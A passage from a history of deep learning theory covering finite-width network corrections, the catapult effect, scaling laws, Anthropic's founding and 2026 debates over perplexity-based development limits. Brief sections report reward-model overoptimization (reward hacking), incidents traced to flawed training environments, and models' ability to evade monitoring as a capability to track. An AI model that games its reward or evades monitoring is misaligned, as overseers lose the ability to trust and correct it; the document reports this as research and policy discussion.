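Yaida tested the theory on one MNIST digit, using three-layer networks with hidden layers of $n$ and $2n$ neurons. For each width, he drew random weights a million times and recorded the output. The corrected theory matched the distribution of outputs down to a width of about 10 for linear networks and about 30 for ReLU networks. He also derived the corresponding correction to Bayesian predictions. In a small test with a squaring nonlinearity, finite-width networks classified new digits better than infinite-width ones when training examples were few, though Yaida wanted larger experiments before relying on this result.

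*Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (Hanin, 2021) describes Yaida's method as the first systematic one for any depth, width and nonlinearity. Yaida credited the idea to a discussion with Yasaman Bahri of Google Brain and thanked Roberts, Boris Hanin, Ethan Dyer and Guy Gur-Ari, so the theorists at the two companies were in close contact.

### Counting a Feynman diagram

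A month earlier, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019) had published a quicker way to find the power of $n$ in such averages, in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*. Feynman diagrams are drawings that physicists use to keep track of the terms in a long calculation. The two Google researchers adapted a version that Gerard 't Hooft had developed for theories with large matrices.

The simplest case is a linear network with one hidden layer and the number 1 as its input:

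$$f = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i u_i,$$

with all weights drawn from a Gaussian of variance 1. To find the average of $f^4$, draw four dots, one for each copy of $f$. The average of a product of Gaussian variables is a sum over all the ways of pairing them, so join the dots in pairs with solid lines for the $v$ weights, and again in pairs with dashed lines for the $u$ weights. A line means that the two copies use the same hidden neuron. All the dots on a closed loop therefore share one neuron, which can be any of the $n$. Each loop contributes a factor of $n$, and each dot contributes $1/\sqrt n$ from the definition of $f$.

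Suppose the solid lines join dots 1–2 and 3–4. If the dashed lines join the same pairs, there are two separate loops, and the diagram equals $n^2 \times (1/\sqrt n)^4 = 1$. If the dashed lines join 1–3 and 2–4 instead, there is a single loop, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 3 and back to 1, and the diagram equals $n \times 1/n^2 = 1/n$.

There are three ways to pair the dots with solid lines and three with dashed lines, so there are nine diagrams. The pairings match in three of them and differ in six. The average of $f^4$ is therefore $3 + 6/n$, or $3(1+2/n)$. A Gaussian output would give 3, so the correction factor is $1+2/n$, the same as in the recursion above.

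Training involves slopes as well as outputs. When two slopes are taken with respect to the same weight and summed over all weights, as in the neural tangent kernel, their dots must share at least one line. Dyer and Gur-Ari turned this into a rule that needs no drawing. If an average contains $m$ dots, and the shared slopes connect them into $n_e$ groups of even size and $n_o$ groups of odd size, the average is at most of order

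$$n^{\,n_e + n_o/2 - m/2}.$$

The kernel's rate of change during training involves four dots, three in one group and one in another. The exponent of $n$ is $0 + 1 - 2 = -1$, so the kernel changes by order $1/n$. Jacot and colleagues had proved only a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$.

For general deep networks the rule is a conjecture. The paper proves it for linear networks of any depth, for ReLU networks when all inputs are equal, and for smooth nonlinearities with one hidden layer. Experiments with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192 agreed with it. For one average with a predicted exponent of −1, the measured exponents were −0.98 for linear networks, −1.03 for ReLU and −1.01 for tanh. In another case the bound was −1 but two of the three measured exponents were about −2, so a quantity can be smaller than the bound, and the rule doesn't give coefficients.

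The first correction to training itself comes from a chain of equations. The kernel's rate of change depends on a function of three inputs, whose own rate of change depends on a function of four, and so on. At order $1/n$, the chain can stop at the function of four inputs, and the remaining equations can be solved. *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) extended the diagrams to convolutional networks and skip connections.

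### The catapult effect

Bahri, Dyer and Gur-Ari then helped find a case where these corrections fail. In a linear model trained on squared error, each step of gradient descent multiplies the largest component of the error by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel. This eigenvalue also measures how sharply the loss curves. If $\eta$ is above $2/\lambda$, the error grows at every step and training should diverge, yet engineers often train real networks successfully at such rates.

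Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explained this using the same one-hidden-layer linear network, trained to output 0. Its output and kernel obey two exact equations:

$$f_{t+1} = f_t - \eta\lambda_t f_t + \frac{\eta^2 f_t^3}{n}, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \left(4-\eta\lambda_t\right)\frac{\eta f_t^2}{n}.$$

At infinite width the terms with $1/n$ vanish, so $\lambda$ stays fixed and the output explodes when $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_0$. At finite width the output grows only until $f^2$ is comparable to $n$. The second equation then pulls $\lambda$ down quickly, provided $\eta\lambda$ is below 4. Once $\lambda$ has fallen below $2/\eta$, the error can shrink for good. Following the equations by hand for $n = 1{,}000$, $\lambda_0 = 2$, $f_0 = 1$ and $\eta = 1.5$ gives:

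| Step | Output $f$ | Loss $f^2/2$ | Kernel $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 99 | 1.87 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 185 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 37 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.17 |

The loss rises almost four hundredfold before it falls, and training ends in a much flatter part of the loss landscape. This is called the catapult effect, and in this model it occurs for learning rates between $2/\lambda_0$ and $4/\lambda_0$. Below that range the network behaves like its linear approximation, and above it $\lambda$ rises and training diverges.

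They then looked for the same thresholds in real networks, including a ReLU network with three hidden layers on MNIST and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The curvature stayed constant below $2/\lambda_0$ and decreased above it, as predicted, and the initial rise in the loss lasted fewer than ten steps. The upper limit differed, however. ReLU networks trained up to about $12/\lambda_0$, an experimental value that the model doesn't explain.

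The evidence that the catapult improves generalization is weaker. With a fixed number of training steps, the best accuracy always came from learning rates above $2/\lambda_0$. But a small learning rate moves the weights less in the same number of steps, so the team also compared runs with the same product of learning rate and steps. In that comparison, the residual network still did best above the threshold, but a convolutional network did about equally well at all rates up to the maximum, and its accuracy was unrelated to the curvature. All of these experiments used squared error and plain gradient descent, whereas language models are trained with a different loss and optimizer. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) later found a catapult effect in linear classifiers with logistic and exponential losses.

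The catapult is a problem for the $1/n$ expansion because, when $f^2$ reaches the size of $n$, a term such as $f^2/n$ is no longer small, and every later term in the series matters as much as the first. Lewkowycz and colleagues concluded that no finite number of corrections can describe this phase. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) compares the boundary at $2/\lambda_0$ to a phase transition because the boundary becomes sharper as the width grows.

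### The Principles of Deep Learning Theory

The textbook, which first appeared online in 2021, grew out of research with Hanin, a mathematician at Princeton. Roberts and Yaida wanted a formula for the function that a finite network computes after training. They start by expanding this function around the initial weights $\theta$:

$$f(x;\theta^*) = f + \sum_p \Delta\theta_p\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_p} + \frac12\sum_{p,q}\Delta\theta_p\,\Delta\theta_q\,\frac{\partial^2f}{\partial\theta_p\,\partial\theta_q} + \dots$$

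Here $\Delta\theta_p$ is the change in weight $p$ during training. At infinite width only the first two terms matter, and they give the linear approximation from the kernel limit. At order $1/n$, the second and third derivatives also contribute, and higher ones can be dropped.

The slopes $\partial f/\partial\theta_p$ act as the network's features, because the kernel compares two inputs by multiplying their slopes. In the kernel limit these features do not change during training. Feature learning returns at order $1/n$, where the second derivatives let the slopes change as the weights move, so the similarities between inputs come to depend on the training labels. The result also depends on the learning algorithm, as it does in practice but not at infinite width.

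The main result is that the corrections depend on the ratio $r = L/n$ of depth to width. In the linear example, each layer multiplies $F$ by $1+2/n$. If depth and width grow at a fixed ratio, the product tends to $e^{2r}$, so a network with 100 layers of 10,000 neurons deviates from a Gaussian about as much as one with 10 layers of 1,000.

When $r$ is close to zero, the network is nearly a kernel method, however many layers it has. When $r$ is small but not zero, the first correction is accurate and the network can learn features. When $r$ is large, the expansion breaks down. Signals explode in some random draws and die out in others, even at criticality, because criticality fixes only the average. In a linear network, the relative variance of the signal size is about $2r$. This is 2% when $r = 0.01$, but it is too large for the expansion when depth equals width.

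More depth therefore brings both more feature learning and more random variation, which suggests that some intermediate ratio is best. To estimate it, the authors calculate the mutual information between two halves of the output layer, meaning how much the values in one half reveal about the other. To the first two orders it rises as $r^2$ and then falls as $r^3$, with a maximum at

$$r^* = \frac{4}{(20+3n_L)\,\nu},$$

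where $n_L$ is the number of outputs. The constant $\nu$ measures how fast fluctuations build up with a given nonlinearity. For ReLU and linear networks it is the 5 and the 2 calculated earlier.

| Nonlinearity | $\nu$ | Best ratio with 10 outputs | Best depth at width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 2/3 | 0.12 | 120 layers |
| None (linear) | 2 | 0.04 | 40 layers |
| ReLU | 5 | 0.016 | 16 layers |

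These numbers are rough because the negative term is two-thirds as large as the positive one at the maximum, so omitted terms could shift the maximum. The book argues that the estimate holds as long as $\nu r^*$ is small, and here it is 0.08. The criterion also applies to random networks before training and does not directly measure accuracy. Pennington and colleagues had trained tanh networks 200 layers deep and 400 wide, a depth-to-width ratio of 0.5, although they used orthogonal weights and the book's formula assumes Gaussian ones.

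An appendix covers residual connections that multiply a layer's input by a number $\gamma$ before adding it to the output. For ReLU, the critical weight variance becomes $\sigma_w^2 = 2(1-\gamma^2)$. Engineers usually set $\gamma = 1$. No positive variance is critical in that case, so these networks need another method, such as normalization, to keep signals stable. The authors argue that residual connections raise the best depth-to-width ratio and so allow deeper networks. By their criterion, the connections are harmful in networks whose ratio is below a certain threshold.

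The book includes no experimental checks of its formulas. It says that the authors verified them privately and that readers can easily do the same. This is probably true of the results for random networks, which Yaida had tested publicly in 2019, but readers have less evidence for the much longer formulas for trained networks.

### From simple networks to GPT-3

A network with 10 layers of width 1,000 has a depth-to-width ratio of 10/1,000 = 0.01. With ReLU, the relative correction to $F$ is about $5 \times 0.01$, or 5%, so one correction should describe the random network well. GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, a ratio of 96/12,288, or about 0.008. By this measure, GPT-3, one of the largest models of its time, was closer to the infinite-width limit than the small network.

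The comparison is loose because GPT-3 is a transformer, and the book mostly treats the plain networks described at the start of this history. In a transformer, attention lets each position in a text use information from other positions. Each of GPT-3's 96 layers contains an attention block and an ordinary two-layer network, with residual connections and normalization around them. It also isn't obvious which width to use, because GPT-3 divides its attention into heads that are 128 numbers wide, which would give a depth-to-width ratio of 96/128, or 0.75.

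The formula for the best ratio transfers even less well. It assumes that a network has few outputs compared with its width, but GPT-3 has about 50,000 outputs, one score for each word fragment. With that many outputs and the ReLU constant, the formula gives a best depth of less than one layer.

Dinan, Yaida and Zhang (2023), in *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*, adapted the method to transformers. They calculated how signals travel forwards and gradients backwards through the attention blocks and ordinary layers of a wide, randomly initialized transformer. They used this to work out how initial weights and learning rates should change with width, and tested the resulting settings on image and language models. Yaida had proposed a family of rules for scaling hyperparameters in 2022. The 2023 paper is closer to the signal-propagation papers than to the second half of the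 book, because it does not derive what a trained transformer has learned. *Don't be lazy* (2025), a paper on training deep transformers efficiently, cites it alongside earlier work on signal propagation and initialization.

### Whether large models are in the perturbative regime

One correction may not be enough for large models. Roberts and Yaida argue that most useful networks have a small ratio of depth to width, and that networks with a large ratio are hard to train anyway. If so, the theory is most accurate for the networks that work well. GPT-3's ratio is small if 12,288 is the right width.

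But this reply is incomplete, because a small ratio is not enough for the expansion to hold. The expansion fails at any width in the catapult phase, where the experiments often found the best accuracy. And if the ratio is small enough that the corrections are about 1%, the changes in features they describe should be modest too, yet large language models appear to learn a great many features. This may be partly because engineers don't have to scale learning rates as the kernel limit requires. In the mean-field limit of two-layer networks, features change substantially even at infinite width, so the kernel limit is the wrong starting point for a $1/n$ expansion of such a network.

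### How alignment researchers received the book

In the book's preface, a sentence hoping for better AI models has its adjective left blank as a joke about the book's purpose. The preface does not present the theory as a safety project, but some alignment researchers saw a use for it. In 2022 one of them condensed the theory's main results into eight pages and recommended it on an online alignment forum. Roberts and Yaida, who had commented on a draft, endorsed the summary in a reply and agreed that connecting effective theory with interpretability would be interesting.

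Much interpretability research had examined individual neurons, but there is no general reason to expect a meaningful property of the data to match a single neuron. The book describes a trained network as a regression model whose features adjust to the data. The summary's main proposal was that these effective features might be more natural units to interpret, and that researchers could look for the images or texts that activate each one most strongly, as they already did for neurons. The author acknowledged that the number of effective features is a serious practical obstacle, since a network has roughly as many of them as it has weights, far more than it has neurons.

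A second idea was to divide interpretability into two tasks, by analogy with reading software. Researchers would first learn the "programming language" that an architecture and its training algorithm produce, and then read the program that a given model has learned. The book addresses the first task, while most interpretability work addresses the second. It is unclear how the analogy applies to circuits, in which a network builds complex features out of simpler ones, because the regression model puts all its features on the same level.

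The author also hoped the theory would help forecasters judge whether existing architectures could scale to human-level AI. Knowing which functions a network can realistically learn would be more informative than knowing that some setting of its weights can approximate almost any function. For example, the theory might rule out plain feedforward networks, though few people expected them to reach that level.

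All of these were research suggestions without new results, so they show that alignment researchers were interested in the theory but not yet doing work that depended on it. Roberts, who later moved to OpenAI, remained cautiously hopeful about language models. Posting as danroberts, he called another forum user's analysis "some evidence" that the book's tools might apply directly to transformers. The theory was used mostly in engineering. *Quick Paper Review*, a forum post about the 2026 paper by Simon and colleagues, still named rules for scaling hyperparameters as perhaps the main concrete application of deep learning theory.

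## Scaling laws and the physicists who helped found Anthropic, 2018 to 2026

The theorists at Google and Facebook started with equations for random networks and worked towards trained ones. At OpenAI, a few physicists instead measured trained models and looked for simple formulas that fitted the measurements. These formulas, called scaling laws, changed how companies build language models, and some companies used them in their safety policies. This group worked more closely with leaders who worried about the dangers of AI than any other physics-trained group in this history.

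### The group around Dario Amodei

Jared Kaplan was a professor of high-energy physics at Johns Hopkins University when he began working with OpenAI. Sam McCandlish and Tom Henighan had physics doctorates from Stanford. All three worked with Dario Amodei, who moved from Google Brain to OpenAI in 2016, led its safety team and later ran its research.

Their papers list their employers but not their teams. Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), attributes the scaling laws to one of several teams under Amodei. By then he oversaw the building of large models as well as safety, so the people who worked for him were not necessarily on a safety team.

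According to Hao, the two jobs were connected. In 2017 another of Amodei's teams began training AI systems from human preferences, first by teaching a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei wanted to try the method on language, but OpenAI's first GPT model was too weak for it. He began working with Alec Radford, who had built that model, and safety researchers then helped train larger models, up to GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

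### The gradient noise scale

The group's first physics-style result was about how large a training batch can usefully be. Gradient descent usually estimates the slope of the loss from a batch of $B$ training examples, because using the whole dataset at every step would take too much computation. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate, and many processors can share the work, but at some point extra accuracy stops helping. McCandlish, Kaplan, Amodei and OpenAI's Dota team worked out where that point is in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018).

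Let $G$ be the true gradient and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ the total variance of the gradients from single examples. A batch estimate then has mean squared length $|G|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma/B$. In the simplest case the loss curves equally in every direction, with curvature $h$, and a step of size $\eta$ changes it on average by

$$-\eta|G|^2 + \tfrac12 h\eta^2\left(|G|^2 + \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{B}\right).$$

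The best step size reduces the loss by

$$\frac{|G|^2}{2h}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\mathcal{B}/B}, \qquad \mathcal{B} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{|G|^2}.$$

$\mathcal{B}$ is the gradient noise scale, the batch size at which noise and signal are equally large. If it is 1,000 and stays constant during training, the formula gives these trade-offs:

| Batch size | Progress per step, compared with a perfect gradient | Steps needed, compared with the minimum | Examples needed, compared with the minimum |
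|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 11 times | 1.1 times |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10,000 | 91% | 1.1 times | 11 times |

The team measured the noise scale on image, text and game-playing tasks and found that it roughly predicted the largest useful batch size. The noise scale usually grew during training, because the true gradient shrinks as the model improves. Harder tasks also tended to have noisier gradients, which helped explain why batches of millions were useful for the video game Dota 2, whereas image classifiers needed far smaller ones.

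The calculation averages over random examples, not random weights, and uses neither $\chi$ nor the infinite-width limit. Its main use was to speed up training by spreading the work over more processors.

### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan and McCandlish then led *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Their ten authors included Henighan, Amodei, Radford and Tom Brown. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary, and measured the loss on new text. For a language model, the loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

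When data and training time were plentiful, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8\times10^{13}.$$

Ten times the parameters therefore multiply the loss by $10^{-0.076}$, or about 0.84. The formula gives:

| Parameters | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 11 |
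| 10 billion | 1.99 | 7.3 |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 5.3 |

Perplexity is $e^L$. A model with a perplexity of 11 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely ones.

The team found similar laws for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power (compute), with an exponent of about 0.050. Ten times more data multiplies the loss by about 0.80, and ten times more compute multiplies it by about 0.89. The team used the 2018 noise-scale analysis to estimate how much compute each run would have needed with an efficient batch size.

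The shape of the network had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This suggests that getting the depth-to-width ratio exactly right gains little in a transformer, though it doesn't refute the best ratio that Roberts and Yaida later calculated for plain networks.

GPT-3 was about a hundred times larger than the biggest model in the study, and its loss still came close to the extrapolated curve.

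### Chinchilla's correction

A company with a fixed amount of compute has to divide it between a larger model and more data. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, a company with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that following this advice would lead to a contradiction at around a trillion parameters, where the formula for compute would predict a lower loss than the formula for data allowed.

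In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Model and data should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the compute. They fitted

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. To test the rule they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but had used about the same compute. Chinchilla saw 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had seen fewer than two.

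Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 result to learning-rate schedules that did not match the length of each run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian and colleagues, 2024) reproduced both laws and found other causes. The 2020 study had left out the compute used by the last layer, used too long a warm-up for small models, and had not retuned the optimizer at each model size. A power law can therefore fit its data very well and still lead to a poor allocation of compute.

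### Explaining the exponents

Simon and colleagues group scaling laws with the laws of Kepler and Hooke, which physicists found by measurement and explained later. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, posted in 2021 and published in 2024, attempts to explain scaling laws and connects them to wide-network theory. Bahri, Dyer and Lee of Google wrote it with Kaplan and Utkarsh Sharma of Johns Hopkins.

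"Explaining Neural Scaling Laws" distinguishes two ways in which the loss can fall. In the variance-limited regime, the model is already close to a limit, and only random variation keeps it from reaching that limit. If the model's size is fixed and the number of training examples, $D$, is very large, what the model learns differs from what it would learn with unlimited data by a random amount of order $1/\sqrt D$. To leading order, positive and negative deviations cancel in the average loss and their squares remain, so the excess loss falls as $1/D$. If the data are fixed and the network is very wide, Dyer and Gur-Ari's expansion gives an excess loss of order $1/n$, where $n$ is the width. The number of parameters, $N$, in a deep network is about $n^2$, so the excess loss falls as $N^{-1/2}$. These exponents should be the same for photographs, digits or text.

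The much smaller exponents of language models belong to the resolution-limited regime, in which the model or the dataset is too small to capture all the detail in the task. Suppose the inputs occupy a $d$-dimensional surface. The spacing between $D$ points on it is proportional to $D^{-1/d}$. If the correct answer varies smoothly, filling the gaps with straight pieces, as a ReLU network does, gives an error proportional to the square of the spacing. The squared-error loss is then proportional to its fourth power:

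$$L \propto D^{-4/d}.$$

Ten times the data cuts the loss by 99% when $d = 2$, but by only 37% when $d = 20$. A network with $N$ parameters can divide the surface into roughly $N$ pieces, so the same exponent applies to model size. For rougher functions, the proven bound is weaker, with an exponent of $1/d$.

Kernel methods, which learn the components of a task with large eigenvalues first, produce the same pattern through a different mechanism. If the $i$-th component contributes $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ to the loss and $D$ examples are enough to learn the first $D$ components, the remaining loss is about $D^{-\alpha}$. Limiting the model to $N$ random features similarly leaves a loss of about $N^{-\alpha}$, which is why data and parameters can share an exponent.

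The experiments supported the variance-limited predictions well, with measured exponents close to 1 for both dataset size and network width across several image datasets and architectures. For the resolution-limited regime, the team trained student networks to imitate random teacher networks, which let them control the dimension of the inputs. The exponents fell as the dimension rose. With real photographs, merging the labels of CIFAR-100 into fewer classes barely changed the exponent, but adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it considerably. Both results fit a theory in which the exponent depends mainly on the geometry of the inputs.

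The theory is much harder to check for language. An exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, and Chinchilla's 0.34 implies about 12. The two fits describe similar models, but only Chinchilla's includes a constant for irreducible loss. Until researchers can measure the relevant dimension of text independently, either number can be made to fit the theory. Predicting scaling laws is still one of the ten open directions that Simon and colleagues list.

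### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, after disputes with its leaders, and started Anthropic in 2021 to put safety first. Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Amodei, who had written the 2020 paper with six others, were among Anthropic's founders. Henighan joined them and co-authored the company's first alignment paper in December 2021. Some of Google's theorists joined later.

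Two of the physicists, McCandlish and then Kaplan, also served as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its main safety policy. The Hertz Foundation credits Kaplan, now chief science officer, with helping to pioneer Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers can use that method without any scaling law, so Kaplan's work on it does not show that the theory contributed to alignment.

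### What safety researchers took from scaling laws

Some alignment research depends on scaling laws. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell and colleagues, 2021) compared training methods by plotting their performance against model size. Models that learned to rank answers by quality did much better than models that only imitated good ones, and the advantage often grew with size. Askell and colleagues were looking for methods that would keep working in larger models, and a comparison at a single size can't show whether a method will.

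At OpenAI, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) applied the approach to Goodhart's law in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. Push too far, and the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to copy it. When they generated many answers and kept the one that a small model scored highest, the true quality followed

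$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, and the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. The study would not exist in this form without scaling laws. But it takes over their empirical method and doesn't use the theory of the exponents.

The other benefit of scaling laws is forecasting. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and argued in its 2023 technical report that knowing a model's abilities before training it could improve safety decisions. The weak point is inferring a model's abilities from its loss. When OpenAI published years of loss figures in November 2026, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in a post quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity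 As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly avoids this problem by using scaling to decide when to test a model. The first version, from 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities each time "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute treats better algorithms as extra hardware, and the policy suggested tracking it through measures such as loss. With the 2020 exponent, a fourfold increase lowers loss by about 7%, so an algorithm that lowered loss by that much would also trigger the tests.

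By 2026 Anthropic was also using an index that measures finished models. According to the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index entered the policy's evaluations with Claude Mythos Preview. It combines many benchmarks by placing models and tests on one scale of ability and difficulty, so scores remain comparable even when each model has taken only some of the tests.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

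In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using loss to limit development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that most new abilities come from a single process, training a model to predict or, equivalently, compress a very large body of data. He published the log-perplexity, or loss, of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code that it keeps out of training. Pachocki had earlier co-authored Greg Yang's paper on hyperparameter tuning.

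GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). These figures are lower than those in the earlier table partly because code is more predictable than ordinary text. Pachocki expected further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposed that companies agree on a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example of such a milestone was a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning.

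Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity their closest approximation to a model's IQ. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

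OpenAI's loss figures were useful even without a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the change might be an artifact of measurement, and the set of held-out code is small. If the acceleration is real, it counters a concern raised in early 2025 by *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), which described growing evidence that progress from pretraining might be stalling.

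Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reported these drawbacks with his figures.

The most important is that loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

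| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Similar to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Such a limit would also barely distinguish GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, which Don't Worry About the Vase noted had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart.

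Kaplan also thought a company could change how it trains a model to make the loss look worse, at almost no cost and without weakening the model. For example, if a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, its loss on that token is 0.11. Blurring the probabilities so that the right token gets 0.6 raises the loss to 0.51 without changing the model's first choice. An inspector could undo this blurring, but changes to the training data would be harder to detect.

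Kaplan's remaining objection, the one most relevant to alignment, is that companies that could not lower their loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models with the wrong aims. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

Comparing companies is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 100 on a passage. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warned that a limit that ignored this difference would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI staff answered that adjusting for this was easy, which is true if everyone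 uses the same test text. Each company currently uses its own, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, as Faisal (2026) explained in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

Kaplan proposes tracking loss together with a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also wanted more attention to monitoring and to AI's share of the research. Kaplan's post also casts doubt on limits based on compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of its most capable, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, the threshold in California's law on frontier AI.

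Kaplan's objections show that a limit on pretraining alone would leave out much of what makes current models capable. Loss can still be useful in combination with other measurements, as Pachocki had proposed. Both sides rely on the regularity that Kaplan helped discover in 2020, but neither needs the explanation of it in terms of surfaces and kernels.

### Whether scaling laws mainly sped up AI

Some critics within the AI safety community think this work did more harm than good. The 2020 paper showed competitors that spending more on larger models would bring predictable improvement. Hao reports that Amodei then insisted on using all ten thousand processors in Microsoft's new supercomputer for GPT-3, although colleagues suggested scaling up more gradually. He argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. After outside developers got access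 to GPT-3 in June 2020, researchers at Google, DeepMind and Facebook pressed for similar resources.

The formulas would probably have appeared without the paper, because a team at Baidu led by Joel Hestness had already published power laws for several kinds of network in 2017. But Hao argues that no other company, in Silicon Valley or China, was ready to spend so much on language models at the time. If so, the decision to build GPT-3 sped up AI progress more than the paper did.

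Amodei's defence in 2019 was that safety research needed capable models. He told Hao that he wanted one strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences." Later work gives this some support. Askell and colleagues found that a prompt asking a model to be helpful, honest and harmless reduced the abilities of small models but caused little or no loss in large ones, which nobody could have learned from small models alone. But the argument only justifies having a capable model to study, not publishing the method for building it or building the largest possible model as quickly as possible.

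Anthropic's founders also defend their work by arguing that others will build powerful AI in any case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which a careful company succeeds commercially and makes rivals compete on safety. He adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, so it matters who the developers are. But a careful company must stay near the front to have this influence, which adds to the pressure on everyone else. By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. A slowdown would have been easier to arrange in 2020, when very few companies could train such models.

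## Hyperparameter transfer and other uses in training, 2019 to 2026

Scaling laws describe well-tuned models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues did not retune their optimizer at each model size, which was one reason their advice on model size was wrong. Tuning means training the same model many times with different learning rates and initial weights, which no company can afford to do with its largest model. Greg Yang's theory of wide networks gives engineers a way to tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one. This technique, called hyperparameter transfer, is probably the theory's main contribution to engineering so far.

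### From signal propagation to Tensor Programs

Yang started from the same equations as the theorists at Google Brain. In *Mean Field Residual Networks* (2017), he and Samuel Schoenholz studied random networks with residual connections, where signals and gradients change much more slowly with depth than in plain networks. The 2019 paper on batch normalization followed. Each new architecture needed its own derivation, which usually treated the backward pass as if it had fresh random weights.

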